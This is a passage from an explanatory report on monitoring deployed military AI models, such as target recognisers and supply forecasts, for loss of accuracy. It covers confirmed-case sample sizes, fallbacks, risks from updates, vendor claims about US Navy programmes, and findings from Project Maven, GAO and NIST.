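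An audit can misjudge a model if the answers it checks against are wrong. Suppose an analyst deciding whether objects are tanks is right 84% of the time, and the model is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on only about 77% of the objects, so an auditor who treats the analyst's answers as the truth will underestimate the model's accuracy. If a decoy fools both, the audit counts the model's mistake as correct and overestimates its accuracy. Auditors therefore need better evidence than the model had, such as a second image from another angle or a photograph from the ground. For supply forecasts, they can count stock at a few randomly chosen units and ask what those units needed but did not get.

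### How many confirmed cases an alarm needs

Suppose a recogniser was right 90% of the time when it entered service, and its accuracy then falls to 80%. The monitoring team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. With *p*₀ for the old accuracy and *p*₁ for the new one, the number of randomly chosen, confirmed cases it needs is about

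*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives (0.494 + 0.337)² / 0.01, or about 69 cases. (It is an approximation. Since errors come in whole numbers, a rule that meets both limits exactly uses 78 cases and raises an alarm at 13 errors.)

At five confirmed cases a day, collecting 69 cases takes two weeks. If each confirmation takes another week to arrive, the team learns of the problem after three weeks. If jamming cuts the link, no cases arrive and the monitor cannot raise an alarm, so the team must not take the absence of an alarm as evidence that the model is working. A force can guard against undetected failures by letting the model's approval lapse after a set number of days without confirmed cases.

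Larger falls in accuracy take fewer confirmed cases to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 250 cases, or 50 days, while a fall to 50% takes only eight cases, with an alarm at three errors. Testing each condition separately can therefore save time. For example, if a tenth of the images show snow, and accuracy on those images falls from 90% to 50% but stays at 90% elsewhere, overall accuracy falls only to 86%. Detecting that overall fall would take about 390 cases, or 11 weeks. Testing the snow images separately would take eight confirmed cases, which arrive in 16 days at a rate of one every two days.

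More tests mean more false alarms. One test run every two weeks with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 1.3 false alarms a year, and separate tests for ten conditions would produce about 13. If each false alarm takes a working model out of use, users may start to ignore the alarms.

### After an alarm

The first step is to use the model only in conditions where its accuracy on confirmed cases is still acceptable. A recogniser that fails in snow may stay in use over bare ground. In other conditions, analysts go back to searching images themselves, as operators in the 18th Airborne Corps did when they switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. For supplies, planners can use a simpler forecast, such as each unit's average over its last confirmed reports. This may be less accurate in ordinary times, but it has fewer inputs that can fail.

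The corps's team of about 20 could not do by hand the work it did with Maven. A force whose fallback is manual analysis has to keep enough trained analysts or accept that it will find far fewer targets.

Engineers can then rerun the model on stored test images. If its score has dropped, the fault is probably in the software or its installation. If the score is unchanged, the conditions have probably changed, and developers need labelled examples of the new conditions to retrain the model.

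The retrained model should pass tests on both the new conditions and the old ones. Engineers can also run it in the background, where users don't see its answers, and compare it with the version in service. To find out which is more accurate, analysts only need to check the images on which the two versions differ. Suppose they differ on 60 of 1,000 images, and the new version is right on 40 of these, the old one on 15 and neither on five. The new version is then 2.5 percentage points more accurate. Analysts should still examine the 15 images that only the old version got right, because they could all show the same type of tank.

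Releasing the update to a few units first limits the damage if it fails. Those units also need to keep the earlier version, with its settings and thresholds, so that they can switch back quickly. Switching back doesn't reverse changes in field conditions, so if the earlier version failed in snow, units also have to restore the restriction on using it in snow.

### How an update can make a model worse

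Retraining can cause the forgetting described earlier, because errors on a vehicle type that is missing from the new training images add nothing to the loss. If T-62s make up 1% of recent images and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, which a small gain on other vehicles can hide. The opponent may then take old T-62s out of storage. Developers can mix old images into each round of training and require a minimum score for every vehicle type, including those that nobody has seen for a year.

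An update can also train the model on wrong labels. If developers save time by reusing the model's own labels, every launcher it called a lorry becomes a training example of a lorry. If they mistake decoys for real tanks, the next version will be more likely to identify decoys as tanks.

Slow falsification is particularly hard to notice in a supply forecast. Suppose an intruder lowers a unit's reported use by 5% each week, and the software raises an alarm only if use changes by more than 10% from one week to the next. After 12 weeks, the retrained model forecasts 54 items a day for a unit that needs 100, without any alarm. Comparing each week with a fixed period before the first change would have raised an alarm in the third week. A real fall in demand would also raise that alarm, so somebody would have to count the stock to find out which had happened.

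The same thing can happen with updates made in good faith. If a new version can be released as long as it scores at most one point below the last, 20 updates that each lose half a point will all pass, and the model ends up ten points worse. Testers should therefore also compare each version with a fixed earlier one. They also need to add new test images regularly, because with daily updates they will use the same withheld images hundreds of times, and versions that happen to suit those images will tend to be selected.

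### Updating models in the US Navy

Vendors now offer to update models much faster than the armed forces used to. On 28 April 2026, the Texas software company Striveworks (2026) announced that it had shown the US Navy that AI could run on several vessels at once, "maintaining accuracy even as conditions change at sea". The company says its software takes in new data continuously and delivers retrained models within hours. It also reports moving models between different vessels and sensors in various sea states.

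In *Striveworks Demonstrates Ability to Update AI Continuously at Sea*, Burgess names Naval Sea Systems Command as the company's partner. Jim Rebesco, the chief executive, told him that Striveworks usually aims to have an updated model fully tested within 24 hours and mostly needs much less time. Rebesco also said the company has the data and results, but neither account includes them or quotes a Navy official, so the demonstration is only a vendor's claim so far.

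An outsider would need several measurements to judge it:

- The number of vessels, the dates, and the number and types of targets.
- Accuracy and false alarms before the conditions changed, after they changed, and after the update.
- The accuracy of a model that nobody updated, in the same conditions. Without it, the first model might have coped just as well.
- Accuracy on the old conditions after the update, and the number of updates that failed their tests.

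Update speed is a useful measure, but a team can also release a worse model within hours. Rebesco said that after testing "you know exactly what the performance is", but measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within two percentage points takes some 860 independent cases with known answers. The Navy could label cases quickly in an exercise, where it can know the identity of every ship, but in a war labelling them may take much longer than retraining the model.

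Striveworks also promotes its software as saving bandwidth, because vessels send processed results instead of raw data. This helps when the link is weak, but staff on shore who receive only the detections can't check what the model missed. The vessels could store the raw images and send a small random sample, but neither account states whether they did.

There is better evidence for Project AMMO, the Navy's mine-hunting programme, which uses commercial tools to retrain the models that recognise mines in data from underwater drones. Verdict reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, found that updates took a few days instead of six months. ExecutiveBiz lists five companies whose tools were moving from prototype into production. One of them, Fiddler AI, received a "Success Memo" from the unit for completing its prototype.

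The government figure again measures speed. Commander Shaun Lieb said the project had improved the Navy's ability to detect targets, but the reported figures do not show by how much. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Navy awarded another of the companies, Domino Data Lab, a contract worth up to $99.7 million. The software lets the Navy monitor how its detection models perform in the field and send out corrections. Domino's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. This example was hypothetical and depends on having images of Iranian mines. Faster software shortens training and release, but not the time needed to find the first images.

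Mine hunting may suit this kind of monitoring better than attacks on vehicles do. A mine usually stays where it is, so a diver or a second drone can inspect a suspicious object and confirm what it is. Missed mines are still hard to count unless someone searches part of the area again using another method.

### Evidence from outside the vendors

The most detailed public account of a bad update comes from Project Maven. The National Academies report that in 2019 or 2020, the team tested a new version of a deployed image-recognition model and found that it performed worse than the old one. Every earlier update had improved the model, and the users needed this one immediately. The team repeated the test with more data and got the same result. It could have assumed the test was wrong and released the update, but it decided to wait.

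The cause was staff turnover at the vendor. Several key data scientists had left, and their replacements knew the model less well and had not tested the new version enough. The developers then improved and retrained it, and the team retested it before release. Because the team had its own test data, it could catch a problem that the vendor had missed. Checking a model before an update can therefore work, but this case is not evidence of how well anyone would have noticed a similar loss caused by new conditions in the field.

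The account includes no accuracy figures, and it isn't fully independent because Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, sat on the committee that wrote it. According to the account, the Pentagon had set no formal performance requirements for the models, so the team and the users decided together whether a version was good enough. This was a weakness in the process because, without an agreed minimum accuracy to trigger an alarm, people can end up negotiating over each loss of accuracy.

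More recent reviews suggest that monitoring is still underdeveloped. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and interviewed officials from Maven and the Army's Project Linchpin. Agencies had difficulty in six areas, including early testing and continuous evaluation. The Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, though it agreed to start. GAO also reports that FEMA, the civilian disaster agency, used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the vendor to test the software after the award. A military buyer with such a contract would have to monitor the model itself, possibly without access to the training data.

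*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, reached a similar conclusion after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It describes validated monitoring methods as "nascent" and lists drift detection among the open problems. It mainly concerns generative AI, such as chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about target recognisers and supply forecasts. Those models should be easier to score, since a vehicle has one correct name and a unit's demand is a number, but the correct answer is harder to find out in a war.
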